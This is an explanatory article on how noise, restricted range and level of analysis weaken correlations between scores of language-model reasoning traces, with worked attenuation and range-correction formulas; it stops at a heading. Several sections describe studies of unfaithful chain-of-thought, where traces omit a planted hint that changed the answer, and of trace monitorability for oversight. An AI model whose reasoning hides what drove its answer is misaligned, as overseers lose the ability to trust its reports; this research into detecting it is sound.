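# Noise, range and level of analysis in correlations between measures of reasoning quality

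## Four scores for reasoning and two readings of a weak correlation

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often write out some working before answering a question, which researchers call a reasoning trace or chain of thought. Developers select good traces to train new models on, and people who oversee models read traces for signs of error or intended misbehaviour. Both groups need to tell good traces from poor ones, and "good" can mean at least four things: the final answer is correct, the steps follow from one another, the text reflects what actually produced the answer, or a reader can follow it.

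Studies that score traces on two of these properties sometimes find only a weak link between them. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) measured how much a model's steps and answers depended on earlier text that the trace does not present as their support. On mathematical questions and questions that combine several facts, this measure had a weak or inconsistent association with whether the answer was correct. Such a result may mean that the properties are separate, so knowing one is little help in guessing the other. It may also mean that they are related but the study could not show it, because its scores were noisy, its traces were too similar, or it made the comparison across the wrong units.

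### The properties and the usual ways of scoring them

Accuracy is whether the final answer is correct or, over many questions, how often it is correct. The score doesn't depend on the trace. Scoring requires only an answer key, which explains much of accuracy's popularity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard test sets for language models) and found that 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching, which checks whether the model's answer is identical to the one in the key.

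Step validity measures whether each step of a trace follows from the problem and the earlier steps. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) recommends mechanical checks where the subject allows them, such as redoing the arithmetic or running a proof checker, and treats grading by rubric as weaker evidence. Much mathematical work written in ordinary prose is hard to check mechanically, so someone has to read it. For *ProcessBench* (2024), Zheng, Zhang and colleagues hired annotators with doctoral-level mathematical expertise to find the earliest faulty step in each of 3,400 solutions. They asked for the earliest because it is unclear whether the steps after an error should count as valid. If a model computes x = 2 when x is 3, the algebra that follows can be correct but use the wrong value. They kept a solution only if three annotators, out of at most five, agreed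 on its label, and roughly 30% of solutions were discarded during annotation. At larger scale, researchers replace the experts with either a process reward model, which is trained to score individual steps, or a judge model, which is a general-purpose model instructed to grade.

Faithfulness is whether the trace reflects what determined the model's answer. However, the survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) found that authors most often use the word to mean consistency with the question and the previous steps, which is much closer to step validity. Two papers that report on "faithfulness" may therefore have measured different things.

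Nobody can judge faithfulness, in the sense that matters here, from the text of a trace alone, so researchers experiment on the model. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) lists the main families of test: editing the input or the trace to see whether the answer changes, planting a hint to see whether the trace mentions it, and erasing from the model the knowledge that a step uses. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) ran the hint test by recording a model's answer to a multiple-choice question, then asking again with an added hint, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor favours another option. They kept the cases in which the model switched to the hinted option. A judge model, which agreed with their own labels 80% of the time, then checked whether the new trace acknowledged the hint, and they counted the trace as unfaithful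 if it did not.

Tests that edit the trace go back to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). Lanham, Chen and colleagues cut traces short, added mistakes to them, reworded them, or replaced them with rows of dots, then checked whether the answer changed. If a model gives the same answer after most of its trace is removed, the trace probably did not produce that answer. With the model they used, having the trace changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school-level science questions and more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems.

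Legibility is how well a given reader, human or model, can follow and use a trace. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, had a judge model score traces from 0 to 4 on whether the person who asked the question could follow them. Confused or mistaken reasoning can earn full marks if it is easy to read. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, instead tested readers directly. They gave small models the opening portion of a larger model's trace, cut at many different lengths, and recorded how often the small models went on to reach the correct answer. A trace that suits a human asker may not suit a small model.

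### One problem, four traces

A problem that Lanham and colleagues took from a set of algebra questions shows how a trace can have some of the properties without the others. In an invented country, 30% of people own at least one television, and 24% of those own at least four. What percentage of the whole population owns at least four? The answer is 0.24 × 0.3 = 0.072, or 7.2%. The first three of the four traces below are made up.

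The first contains two false statements whose errors cancel out: "0.24 × 0.3 = 0.72, and 0.72 is 7.2%." Suppose the model did take its answer from this text.

The second contains working that doesn't affect its answer. It reproduces the correct calculation word for word, but the prompt also included a professor's remark that 7.2% is right, and the model would have answered 7.2% even if dots had replaced the calculation.

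The third trace is the correct calculation in Chinese, in reply to an English question, and this time the answer depends on the calculation. On the scale of Emmons and colleagues, a trace in a different language from the prompt scores 0.

The fourth comes from an experiment by Lanham and colleagues, who changed 24% to 20% partway through a trace and let the model continue. It calculated 20% of 30% as 6%, did not find that among the options, and chose 4.67%.

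| Trace | Correct answer | Valid steps | Faithful | Legible to the asker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling slip | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Idle working | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Working in Chinese | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Swapped figure | no | no | yes | yes |

A grader who only reads the text cannot distinguish idle working, which does not affect the answer, from a trace that produced its answer, because the text is identical. Telling them apart requires an experiment on the model, so *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) combines a check on the steps with a separate test of whether changing a pivotal step changes the answer. It gives limited credit to a trace whose text supports the answer but does not affect it.

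The table has no row for solutions with valid steps and a wrong answer. If every step follows and the last step is the answer, the answer should be right unless the answer key is wrong. Zheng and colleagues found such solutions in fewer than 1% of cases and discarded them. Accuracy and step validity are therefore defined differently but still connected, since valid steps almost guarantee a correct answer, though the steps behind a correct answer may well be invalid.

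### From different definitions to a number

None of this settles how often the properties separate in practice. Height and weight are different properties too, and tall people still tend to be heavier. The usual measure of such a tendency is the correlation coefficient, a number between −1 and 1. To compute it, express each score as a distance from its average, in standard deviations (the standard deviation is the typical spread of the scores). Then multiply the two distances for each unit and take the mean of the products:

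r = (1/n) Σ z<sub>x</sub> z<sub>y</sub>

Here z<sub>x</sub> and z<sub>y</sub> are the two distances for one unit and n is the number of units. If units with high scores on one measure tend to have high scores on the other, and likewise for low scores, the products are mostly positive and r approaches 1. If the scores have no linear relation, the positive and negative products cancel and r is near 0. Spearman's ρ applies the same formula to ranks instead of scores.

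The counts in *ProcessBench* allow a calculation of this kind, with answers scored 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, and steps scored 1 if all are valid and 0 if any is faulty. Among solutions with correct answers, 7 of 200 for grade-school problems contained a faulty step, compared with 259 of 500 for the hardest olympiad problems. The correlation between correct answer and valid steps is 0.97 for the grade-school problems and 0.56 for the olympiad ones. These values would not carry over to a model's everyday output, because *ProcessBench* deliberately collected equal numbers of right and wrong answers and dropped the rare wrong answers with sound steps. They also concern models from 2024 and earlier. But the correlation differed between the two sets of problems even though the definitions were the same, so its strength depends on the problems used and has to be measured.

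### Scores, constructs and levels

It also depends on the measure used. Psychologists call a property that can't be measured directly a construct, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the term to the abilities of language models. Faithfulness, for example, is a construct, and the share of traces that mention a planted hint is a score for it. Bean and colleagues illustrate the difference with the well-known benchmark GSM8K, where the construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the score is the percentage of exact matches. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the construct it is named after. (Step validity is a separate concept that concerns the reasoning, not the measurement.) One sign of construct validity is that scores for the same construct correlate strongly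 with each other, and more strongly than with scores for other constructs.

Two tests of faithfulness can give different results for the same traces. In Zaman and Srivastava's experiments, the hint test classed at least 80% of the traces as unfaithful for every model, dataset and kind of hint. When they ran those same traces through the test that replaces the reasoning with dots, many were classed as faithful, including 60% for one small model and one kind of hint. A weak correlation between "faithfulness" and accuracy could therefore appear with one test and not with another. Researchers also don't usually report how uncertain their scores are. Bean and colleagues found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in only 16% of the benchmark papers they reviewed.

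Then there is the matter of what counts as one data point. The level of analysis can be any of these:

- a trace, so that each piece of working contributes its own pair of scores;
- an item, meaning one question, with scores averaged over several attempts at it;
- a run, meaning one training run of a model, or a checkpoint, a saved state within a run;
- a model, with scores averaged over everything it wrote.

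Correlations at different levels measure different things. A within-model correlation, computed across the items or traces of a single model, shows whether that model's more faithful traces are also its more accurate ones. A between-model correlation, computed across the averages of several models, shows whether the more accurate models are also the more faithful ones. A pooled correlation combines all traces from all models, so it mixes the two. The choice of level can change the results. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (2024), a study of automatic scores for generated text, compared several ways of grouping outputs before correlating them, and the ranking of the scores changed with the grouping.

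Across twelve models, Roytburg and colleagues report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and how much a model's traces helped smaller models. The more accurate models tended to write less useful traces. The usefulness score drew only on traces that ended in a correct answer, so the correlation doesn't show whether a given model's correct traces are easier to use than its mistaken ones. A reader could easily miss this and apply a result about differences between models to traces from a single model.

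### A correlation of 0.25

Suppose a team scores a thousand traces for step validity and faithfulness and finds a correlation of 0.25. The figure is invented, but it is the sort people cite to claim that two properties are distinct. Taken at face value, it means that a trace one standard deviation above average on one score will be, on average, a quarter of a standard deviation above average on the other, and that a linear prediction from either score accounts for about 6% of the variance in the other.

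The team may have found two distinct constructs. But random error in either score pulls a correlation toward zero, so the true relation could be much stronger than 0.25. The correlation may also be weak because the sample had a restricted range, with nearly every trace near one end of a scale. Emmons and colleagues, for example, tested five models on their legibility scale, and all five averaged above 97% of full marks. Or the traces may come from several models, with the relation running one way between models and the opposite way within each. Pooling the traces would then hide both relations, and inferring the relation within models from the one between them would be the ecological fallacy. Several of these explanations can be true at once.

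A score's other correlations help a little in judging how noisy it is. Liu and colleagues found that answer-level unfaithfulness consistently rose with uncertainty in the model's predictions, so the score cannot be pure noise, though it may be partly noise. Some of this correlation could also come from a shared method of measurement, since the researchers built the score from the model's own probabilities.

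The explanation determines whether one score can stand in for another. Evaluators would gladly use accuracy in place of step validity, because an answer key costs almost nothing and doctoral-level annotators are expensive. An overseer would like to assume that a trace that reads clearly also reveals what drove the answer. If random error explains the 0.25 correlation, averaging over more traces or more judges will bring the scores into agreement, and the cheaper score may be good enough for comparing models even where it is useless for judging a single trace. If the scores measure different things, averaging will not make one a substitute for the other.

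Using a poor proxy for reasoning quality already has a visible effect in training. *PRO-Step* (2026) describes a method that trains models to answer questions from retrieved documents, partly by showing them pairs of traces, one preferred and one rejected. Choosing the preferred trace by its final answer alone let in traces with a correct answer but a flawed step at a rate of 19.8%. The rate fell to 10.7% when a process reward model guided the choice.

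## Theory: random error lowers a correlation

Two gradings of the same trace often give different marks. A judge model's output is partly random, a human annotator can miss a mistake one day and catch it the next, and a model continuing from an edited trace may reach a different answer on a second attempt. If a study has measured the size of this random error, a short formula shows how far the error can explain a weak correlation, such as the 0.25 in the invented example.

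### The attenuation formula

Write each score as a stable part plus an error:

X = T<sub>X</sub> + E<sub>X</sub> and Y = T<sub>Y</sub> + E<sub>Y</sub>

The stable part, T, is the average score a trace would get over unlimited repeat measurements. The error, E, is the score from one measurement minus T. Errors average zero for every trace, and the error in X is independent of the error in Y.

Because the errors average zero whatever the stable part is, the variance of X (the square of its standard deviation) equals the variance of T<sub>X</sub> plus the variance of E<sub>X</sub>. Reliability is the stable part's share of the total:

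R<sub>X</sub> = Var(T<sub>X</sub>) / Var(X)

Now multiply each trace's distance from the average on X by its distance on Y, and take the mean of the products. This is the covariance. Splitting each distance into a stable part and an error gives four kinds of product, and the three that involve an error average zero. Noise therefore leaves the covariance unchanged. But a correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, and noise makes both of those larger. The standard deviation of T<sub>X</sub> is that of X times √R<sub>X</sub>, and the same holds for Y, so

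r<sub>observed</sub> = r<sub>true</sub> × √(R<sub>X</sub> × R<sub>Y</sub>)

Here r<sub>true</sub> is the correlation between the stable parts.

If a step-validity score has a reliability of 0.5 and a faithfulness score has a reliability of 0.6, the ceiling on their observed correlation is about 0.55, the square root of 0.5 × 0.6. They would reach it only if their stable parts agreed perfectly. A true correlation of 0.8 would be observed as about 0.44, and the invented study's observed 0.25 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.46.

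The textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* derives the same shrinkage from independent errors and notes that increasing the number of observations does not remove it. Scoring ten thousand traces would therefore let the team estimate the 0.44 more precisely, but would not raise it.

Dividing the observed correlation by √(R<sub>X</sub> × R<sub>Y</sub>) reverses the shrinkage. This correction for attenuation goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman's *The Proof and Measurement of Association between two things* (1904). Spearman wanted researchers to express a correspondence as a number instead of in words such as "large" or "small". Karl Pearson had already given the correlation coefficient its modern form, but, according to PMC Lab, his mathematics was little use to most psychologists, and Spearman explained correlation, reliability and the correction in simpler terms.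 Some eminent authorities opposed the correction. Spearman (1910) answered that a correlation between two things has little scientific value if it depends as much on "the mere efficiency with which they happen to have been measured" as on the things themselves.

### Averaging repeats and estimating reliability

Averaging several measurements of each trace reduces the error. The average of k independent errors has 1/k of the variance of one error, while the stable part keeps all of its variance. If one measurement has reliability R<sub>1</sub>, the average of k measurements has reliability

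R<sub>k</sub> = k R<sub>1</sub> / (1 + (k − 1) R<sub>1</sub>)

Spearman and William Brown published this formula independently in 1910, and it carries both their names. For the two scores in the example, with a true correlation of 0.8, it gives:

| Repeats averaged | Reliability of step validity | Reliability of faithfulness | Ceiling | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
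| 2 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.74 |

All of this requires an estimate of reliability, which requires repeat measurements. In the split-half method, the researcher divides each unit's repeats in half, averages each half, and correlates the two sets of averages across units. This correlation is the reliability of half the data. The Spearman–Brown formula with k = 2 converts it to the reliability of all the data.

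The intraclass correlation uses every repeat at once. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, use it to study noise in numbers computed from trained models. It compares the mean square within units (MSW), which measures how much the repeats of one unit disagree, with the mean square between units (MSB), which measures how much the units' averages differ. With K repeats per unit,

reliability of the K-repeat average = 1 − MSW / MSB

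reliability of one measurement = (MSB − MSW) / (MSB + (K − 1) MSW)

If a team grades every trace twice and finds an MSB of 3 and an MSW of 1, the average of the two grades has a reliability of 0.67 and a single grade has a reliability of 0.50. If the grades were pure noise, MSB and MSW would be about equal and the estimate would be near zero. In small or noisy samples the estimate can be negative, although a true reliability cannot.

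The researcher also has to decide what counts as a repeat. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, distinguishes giving the same test again (test–retest reliability), giving an equivalent version of the prompt (parallel forms), and comparing several indicators of one construct (internal consistency). These can give different reliabilities for the same score. A judge model that grades a fixed trace identically ten times has perfect test–retest reliability but may change its grade when someone rewords the instructions.

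### Where the assumptions fail

The derivation assumed that the two scores have independent errors. If the errors correlate, one of the products that should have averaged zero no longer does, and the formula gains a term:

r<sub>observed</sub> = r<sub>true</sub> √(R<sub>X</sub> R<sub>Y</sub>) + r<sub>error</sub> √((1 − R<sub>X</sub>)(1 − R<sub>Y</sub>))

With reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 and an error correlation of 0.5, the extra term is 0.22. Two uncorrelated constructs would then have an observed correlation of 0.22, and correcting it for attenuation would raise it to 0.41. If the true correlation were 0.8, the observed one would be 0.66, and the correction would raise it to 1.21, which is impossible for a correlation.

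Shared errors arise easily when both scores come from the same trace. Suppose a study compares items, and each item's scores are meant to represent how the model usually handles that question. If the only trace collected for an item happens to go badly, its step validity and legibility may both be low, and the two scores will agree for a reason that a second trace would not reproduce. Using the same judge to grade both properties can add more shared errors.

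Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, show how large the inflation can be. They asked models benchmark questions with and without a long stretch of meaningless pseudo-words in front, and measured how much the accuracy on each question changed. They then checked whether a model's accuracy changed more on questions where it had already been uncertain. When they estimated the uncertainty and the squared change in accuracy from the same trials, the correlation was 0.66. When they used separate trials for each, it fell to 0.21. Separate trials remove the shared error but not the ordinary attenuation. They estimated that even a perfect relation between these two measures would have shown a correlation of only about 0.43, so 0.21 is about half the maximum.

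Reliability also doesn't detect a constant bias, but a judge that gives every trace one mark too many doesn't change any correlation. A judge that always gives long traces an extra mark is a bigger problem. This preference reappears on every repeat, so it is part of the stable score and raises the reliability even though it has nothing to do with the construct. Lin describes a similar problem with questionnaires. A model that leans toward socially desirable answers gives similar answers to items about different traits, which makes internal consistency artificially high. The attenuation formula recovers the correlation between the stable parts of two scores. Repeated scoring can't show whether those stable parts are step validity and faithfulness, which is a question of construct validity.

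The reliability used to correct a correlation must also match the data. Li and Ni stress that a correlation between single measurements needs the reliability of a single measurement, and a correlation between averages of K measurements needs the reliability of those averages. Suppose a team observes a correlation of 0.44 between single grades but divides by 0.92, the ceiling for ten-grade averages. It will report 0.48 when the true value is 0.8. Reliability also depends on how much the units being measured differ from each other. If the stable part and the error both have a variance of 1, the reliability is 0.5. If the traces are more uniform, so that the stable part has a variance of only 0.25, the same judge with the same error variance has a reliability of 0.2.

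A repeat can also shift every unit together, for example when one wording of a prompt makes all the questions easier. If every unit gets the same set of wordings, the shift has no effect on the correlation across units. But the intraclass correlation above counts the shift as disagreement within units and so underestimates the reliability, which makes the correction too large. Li and Ni report reliabilities using a version that separates such shifts from the noise.

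### Dividing by a noisy estimate

Even when every assumption holds, the correction divides by an estimate. If that estimate happens to fall near zero, the result explodes.

Li and Ni demonstrate the problem on two scores for how hard an image is for a computer to classify. One measures the size of a model's error early in training, and the other measures how much the model's confidence in the right answer fluctuates during training. The images come from CIFAR-100, a standard collection with 100 classes. Within each class, they correlated the two scores over about 500 images, averaging two training runs with different random seeds (the starting numbers for a run's random choices). They applied Spearman's correction with reliabilities estimated from the same two runs. The corrected correlation exceeded 1 in absolute value in 70 of the 100 classes, and the largest was about 24,000.

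Low reliability was probably not the only cause of the impossible values. In 97 of the classes, both reliabilities passed a loose test for being above zero, so at least 67 of the impossible values came from these classes. The two scores also shared errors, since both came from the same training runs. Across the whole collection, Li and Ni found a correlation of 0.28 between the two scores' errors within a run. In a simulation with two seeds, an error correlation of 0.3 added 0.15 to the estimate.

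Computing the correlation from some runs and the reliabilities from others removes the link between the noise in the numerator and the noise in the denominator. However, Li and Ni prove that the mean squared error of the corrected value (the average of its squared distance from the truth) is still infinite when both estimated reliabilities are positive. This is because the squared correction contains 1 divided by the estimated reliability. Suppose the estimate is about equally likely to fall anywhere in a small stretch above zero. Estimates between 0.001 and 0.01 are then a tenth as common as estimates between 0.01 and 0.1, but they make the fraction ten times as large, so both ranges add the same amount to its average. Every further tenfold step toward zero adds that amount again, and there are infinitely many steps, so the average is infinite.

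The result doesn't rule out the correction for good data. If the true reliability is above zero, the chance of estimating it near zero shrinks exponentially as the number of units grows, and the corrected value converges on the true correlation. The correction is risky in small samples with low reliability. Cutting impossible values back to 1 or −1 makes the error finite but still large. In a simulation with 50 units and reliabilities of 0.2, this gave a mean squared error of 0.52, compared with 0.12 for the uncorrected correlation.

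### Li and Ni's rule

Li and Ni propose correcting the correlation only when the data show that both reliabilities are above zero, and then correcting it by less than the estimated reliabilities imply. Their six-step procedure needs K repeats of each score on N units, an observed correlation (preferably from separate runs), and a significance level, which they set at 0.1.

1. Estimate the reliability of each score with the intraclass correlation.
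2. Test each reliability against zero by comparing MSB / MSW with the value it would exceed only 10% of the time if the score were pure noise. If either score fails, report the uncorrected correlation and mark it as such.
3. For each score that passes, compute an upper confidence bound on the reliability, 1 − (1 − R) / q, where R is the estimate and q comes from the F distribution, the standard distribution for ratios of mean squares. If the noise is Gaussian (follows the bell curve) and equally large for every unit, the bound is at or above the true reliability at least 90% of the time.
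4. Check whether noisier units also tend to have higher or lower scores. If the rank correlation between each unit's variance and its average is beyond 0.5 in either direction, compute a second bound by resampling the units 400 times, and keep the larger of the two.
5. If the observed correlation used a different number of repeats, convert the bounds with the Spearman–Brown formula.
6. Divide the correlation by the square root of the product of the two bounds, and cut the result to lie between −1 and 1.

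Using an upper bound on the reliabilities makes the correction smaller. With Gaussian noise, there is at least an 80% chance that the corrected correlation is no larger in magnitude than it would be with the true reliabilities. The uncorrected correlation also meets this standard, so an estimate that meets it is cautious but not necessarily accurate.

To measure accuracy, Li and Ni simulated studies with three repeats per unit, a true correlation of 0.4 unless stated otherwise, and a reliability of 0.2 for the three-repeat average of each score. They report these mean squared errors:

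| Simulated study | Uncorrected | Li and Ni's rule | Studies left uncorrected by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units | 0.16 | 0.16 | 94% |
| 50 units | 0.12 | 0.12 | 87% |
| 100 units | 0.11 | 0.11 | 75% |
| 500 units | 0.11 | 0.05 | 12% |
| 50 units, true correlation 0.8 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 86% |

The attenuation formula explains the uncorrected column. With reliabilities of 0.2, a true correlation of 0.4 shows as 0.08, which is 0.32 too low and gives a squared error of 0.10. Attenuation therefore causes nearly all of the error with 500 units, and adding more units cannot reduce attenuation. With 50 units, chance variation adds about another 0.02.

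The rule cannot remove this attenuation in small studies. A full correction would multiply the observed correlation by 5, but with 50 units and three repeats the rule multiplies it by at most 2.12 and usually leaves it unchanged. With 500 units the rule more than halves the squared error, though the typical error is still about 0.2. Another method, which uses simulation to choose a minimum value for the reliabilities, did better than the rule when the true correlation was 0.8, with an error of 0.29, but worse in the standard 50-unit setting, with an error of 0.22. Choosing between the two methods would require knowing the true correlation in advance.

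Taking more repeats is a surer remedy for random error than any correction. In these simulations, raising the reliability of each average from 0.2 to 0.8 would take 48 repeats per unit instead of three. Where that is impractical, an interval for the true correlation at least shows the uncertainty. At a reliability of 0.2, the intervals that Li and Ni tried had an average width of about 1.9, out of a possible range of 2.

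The image scores gave a more useful result when Li and Ni used more data, all 50,000 training images. They took one score from one run and the second score from another, and estimated the reliabilities from two further runs. Correction raised the observed correlation from 0.64 to 0.88. Spearman's plain correction gave between 0.89 and 0.98, depending on which runs they used for which purpose. Nobody knows the true value for real images, but all these estimates suggest that the two scores are much more strongly correlated than the observed 0.64.

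### Using the formula without dividing

A researcher can also use the formula in reverse, by assuming a true correlation and calculating how large the observed correlation would be given the noise. Zhang and colleagues did this to test whether different models do worse on the same questions when meaningless text comes first.

Eight models each answered every question 20 times without the pseudo-words and 20 times with them. A model's instability profile is its change in accuracy on each question. On up to 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many subjects, the correlation between two models' profiles averaged 0.00 (95% interval −0.02 to 0.02). Either the models lose accuracy on different questions, or 20 answers per condition are too few to show that they lose it on the same ones.

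To find out, they split each model's trials at random into halves, computed a profile from each half, and correlated the two profiles. Over 200 random splits, the average correlation was 0.60 for the least consistent model and 0.87 for the most consistent. These figures describe half the data. The Spearman–Brown formula converts the lowest to

2 × 0.60 / (1 + 0.60) = 0.75

If two models both have this reliability, noise would remove a quarter of the true correlation, because √(0.75 × 0.75) = 0.75. A true correlation of 0.30 would then show as at least 0.22. The observed average was 0.00, so noise cannot have reduced it from an average true correlation of 0.30. Even the upper end of the interval, 0.02, corresponds to an average true correlation of less than 0.03.

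The argument meets conditions that often fail elsewhere. The reliabilities come from the same questions as the correlations and refer to the same number of trials. Each model's answers were sampled separately, so the models share no sampling error. The calculation also doesn't divide by a reliability that might be near zero. However, both halves of the trials used the same ten stretches of pseudo-words, so the reliability measures how well a profile would reappear with those ten, not with ten new ones.

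The case is weaker on two of the other benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues describe the reliabilities there as comparable, but on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the lowest split-half correlation was 0.22, which converts to a reliability of only 0.36. The next lowest, 0.32, converts to 0.48. A true correlation of 0.30 between those two models would appear as about 0.13. With only 190 questions, chance alone moves a correlation by about 0.07 in either direction, so a study could easily fail to distinguish 0.13 from zero. An average over many pairs of models can still be informative.

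### Correcting only one side

Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, used the correction in a less secure setting. In their data, 272 Taiwanese students had answered seven psychological questionnaires. They gave a model one student's answers to one questionnaire and asked it to complete the others as that student would. Then they compared the correlations between traits in the models' answers with those among the students. The larger models had slopes above 1 in this comparison, which means that they exaggerated the human correlations.

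Noise in the students' answers shrinks the human correlations, so the exaggeration might not be real. Hsu and colleagues corrected the human correlations for attenuation, capping the results at 1 and −1. They did not correct the models' correlations because, they argued, a model has no equivalent of measurement error for an individual subject. For models with at least 7 billion parameters, the corrected slopes were between 1.19 and 1.39.

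Leaving the models' side uncorrected assumes that their answers contain no random error. Hsu and colleagues recorded the answer option with the highest probability, so the same prompt always produces the same answer. But Li and Ni, who score models in the same way, treat different wordings and option orders as repeats, and they found that a single combination of wording and order gave item difficulties a reliability of at most 0.65. If wording adds error to the questionnaire answers too, the models' correlations are also too small, and the exaggeration is larger than Hsu and colleagues report. Omitting the correction is therefore cautious for their claim about large models, but noise could partly explain why the smallest model's uncorrected slope was only 0.52.

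The human side is more fragile, because the result depends on which reliabilities go into the correction. Hsu and colleagues used Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency that treats the items of a questionnaire as repeats of one another. For a questionnaire with k items,

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

The slopes of 1.19 to 1.39 use one alpha for each of the seven questionnaires. When the researchers instead corrected the 16 narrower traits that the questionnaires measure, the slopes fell to between 0.62 and 0.92, and the exaggeration disappeared. Some of these traits had only two items, with alphas as low as 0.30. For two traits with alphas of 0.30 and 0.60, the correction multiplies the human correlation by 2.4.

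Hsu and colleagues argue that alpha is unstable with two items and too low here, which would make the correction too large. Keeping only traits with an alpha of at least 0.80 brought the slopes back to between 1.22 and 1.36, but left five traits and ten pairs. A cutoff of 0.70 left nine traits and 36 pairs, with an average slope of 0.94.

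## Theory: narrow ranges and selected samples

Suppose a team compares accuracy with step validity across models. If the models range from poor to excellent, the more accurate ones will probably also have higher step validity. But among five models that all score between 90% and 92%, accuracy hardly varies, so most of the variation in step validity must come from something else. The correlation among those five will be small even if it is strong across models in general.

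Researchers who study exams have long known about this problem. A university sees later grades only for the applicants it admits, and the entrance exam often predicts grades poorly within that group. According to *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, the psychologist Cyril Burt called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an exam's value for selection by how well it ranks the people already selected. It would be the same mistake to conclude from five similar language models that accuracy does not predict step validity.

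### Selecting on one of the scores

Selection is direct when researchers choose units by one of the two scores, and indirect when they choose by a third variable related to those scores (Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues, 2016, *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*). The standard formula for direct selection is Case 2 in R. L. Thorndike's 1949 textbook on hiring. Brown, Oswald and Converse (2017), in *Estimating Operational Validity Under Incidental Range Restriction*, trace the formula to Karl Pearson's 1903 work.

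To derive it, measure both scores in standard deviations across the full population, where their correlation is R. The best linear prediction of Y is R times X. The predictions have a variance of R², and the scatter around them has a variance of 1 − R². Now keep only units with similar values of X, so that the standard deviation of X falls to a fraction u of what it was. The variance of the predictions falls to R²u², while the scatter stays the same. The correlation among the remaining units is

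r = R u / √(1 − R² + R² u²)

If R is 0.7 and the spread falls to 40%, the variance of the predictions drops from 0.49 to 0.08, the scatter remains at 0.51, and r is 0.28 / √0.588, or 0.37. At 80% of the original spread r would be 0.62, and at 20% it would be 0.19. Solving for R gives the correction:

R = (r/u) / √(1 − r² + r²/u²)

Brown and colleagues give an example in which a correlation of 0.30 in a sample with half the population's spread corresponds to 0.53 in the population.

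The derivation assumes a straight-line relation with equal scatter around the line everywhere. Pfaffel and colleagues report that corrected correlations are usually closer to the truth than uncorrected ones even when these assumptions fail. But scores with a maximum, such as accuracy, can break both assumptions near the top of the scale. A sample of strong models gives too low an estimate of R if the line flattens there, and too high an estimate if the scatter shrinks.

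The correction also needs the population's spread. *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* points out that researchers who study hiring often have to guess this spread, although they know that the population is everyone who applied. Language models have no natural population. Including models from 2022 would widen the spread of accuracy and raise the corrected correlation, so the result means little unless the researcher says which group of models it describes.

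For indirect selection on a third variable Z, Thorndike's Case 3 uses the correlations of all three variables in the selected sample. With k = 1/u² − 1, where u is now the remaining fraction of Z's spread,

R<sub>xy</sub> = (r<sub>xy</sub> + r<sub>xz</sub> r<sub>yz</sub> k) / √((1 + r<sub>xz</sub>² k)(1 + r<sub>yz</sub>² k))

If r<sub>xy</sub> and r<sub>yz</sub> are both 0.30, r<sub>xz</sub> is 0.50 and selection has halved the spread of Z, the population correlation is 0.50.

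Indirect selection probably affected one correlation in *SpatialChain* (Sousa, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026), a test of reasoning about photographs. *SpatialChain* drew its test set from the 1,000 candidate questions with the longest logical descriptions. The correlation between question length and reasoning-trace length was 0.42 in the training set but 0.23 in the test set. Sousa and colleagues suggest that the test questions were too uniform in length. By the Case 2 formula, which is only a rough guide here, the spread of question lengths in the test set would have to be about half that in the training set to explain the whole drop.

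### Correcting for range and noise together

A narrow range also lowers reliability, as the earlier example of more uniform traces showed. If R is now the reliability in the full population, the reliability in the narrow sample is

r = 1 − (1 − R) / u²

If a judge has a reliability of 0.95 across all models, its reliability drops to 1 − 0.05/0.16, or 0.69, in a group with 40% of the full spread, even though its errors are no larger. *Meta-Analysis of Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* uses this relation in reverse, as the Kelley–Otis formula, to correct reliabilities from selected groups of employees. *Indirect Selection* shows that u can also be calculated from the two reliabilities, which helps when nobody has measured the population's spread.

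In the earlier example, the correlation of 0.37 is right if the team picks models by their measured score. If the models really are alike and the score has a reliability of 0.95 in the population, more of the remaining spread is error, which predicts nothing, so the correlation falls from 0.7 to 0.27.

Correcting for both problems can therefore count the same loss twice. Brown and colleagues consider a sample selected directly on X, with noise in Y. The sample has half the population's spread in X, an observed correlation of 0.30, and a reliability for Y of 0.60. Selection on X has also narrowed Y slightly, so the reliability of Y in the population is 0.69. A researcher can divide the correlation by √0.60 and then correct for range, or correct for range and then divide by √0.69. Both give 0.64. Correcting for range and then dividing by √0.60 gives 0.69, which is too high, while dividing by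 √0.69 and then correcting for range gives 0.61, which is too low.

The correction for noise in X, the score used for selection, must come after the correction for range and must use the reliability of X in the population. Brown and colleagues also warn that a corrected correlation, though less biased, has a larger standard error. A correction that doubles the correlation in a study of five similar models therefore doesn't make the study informative.

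### Pass/fail scores

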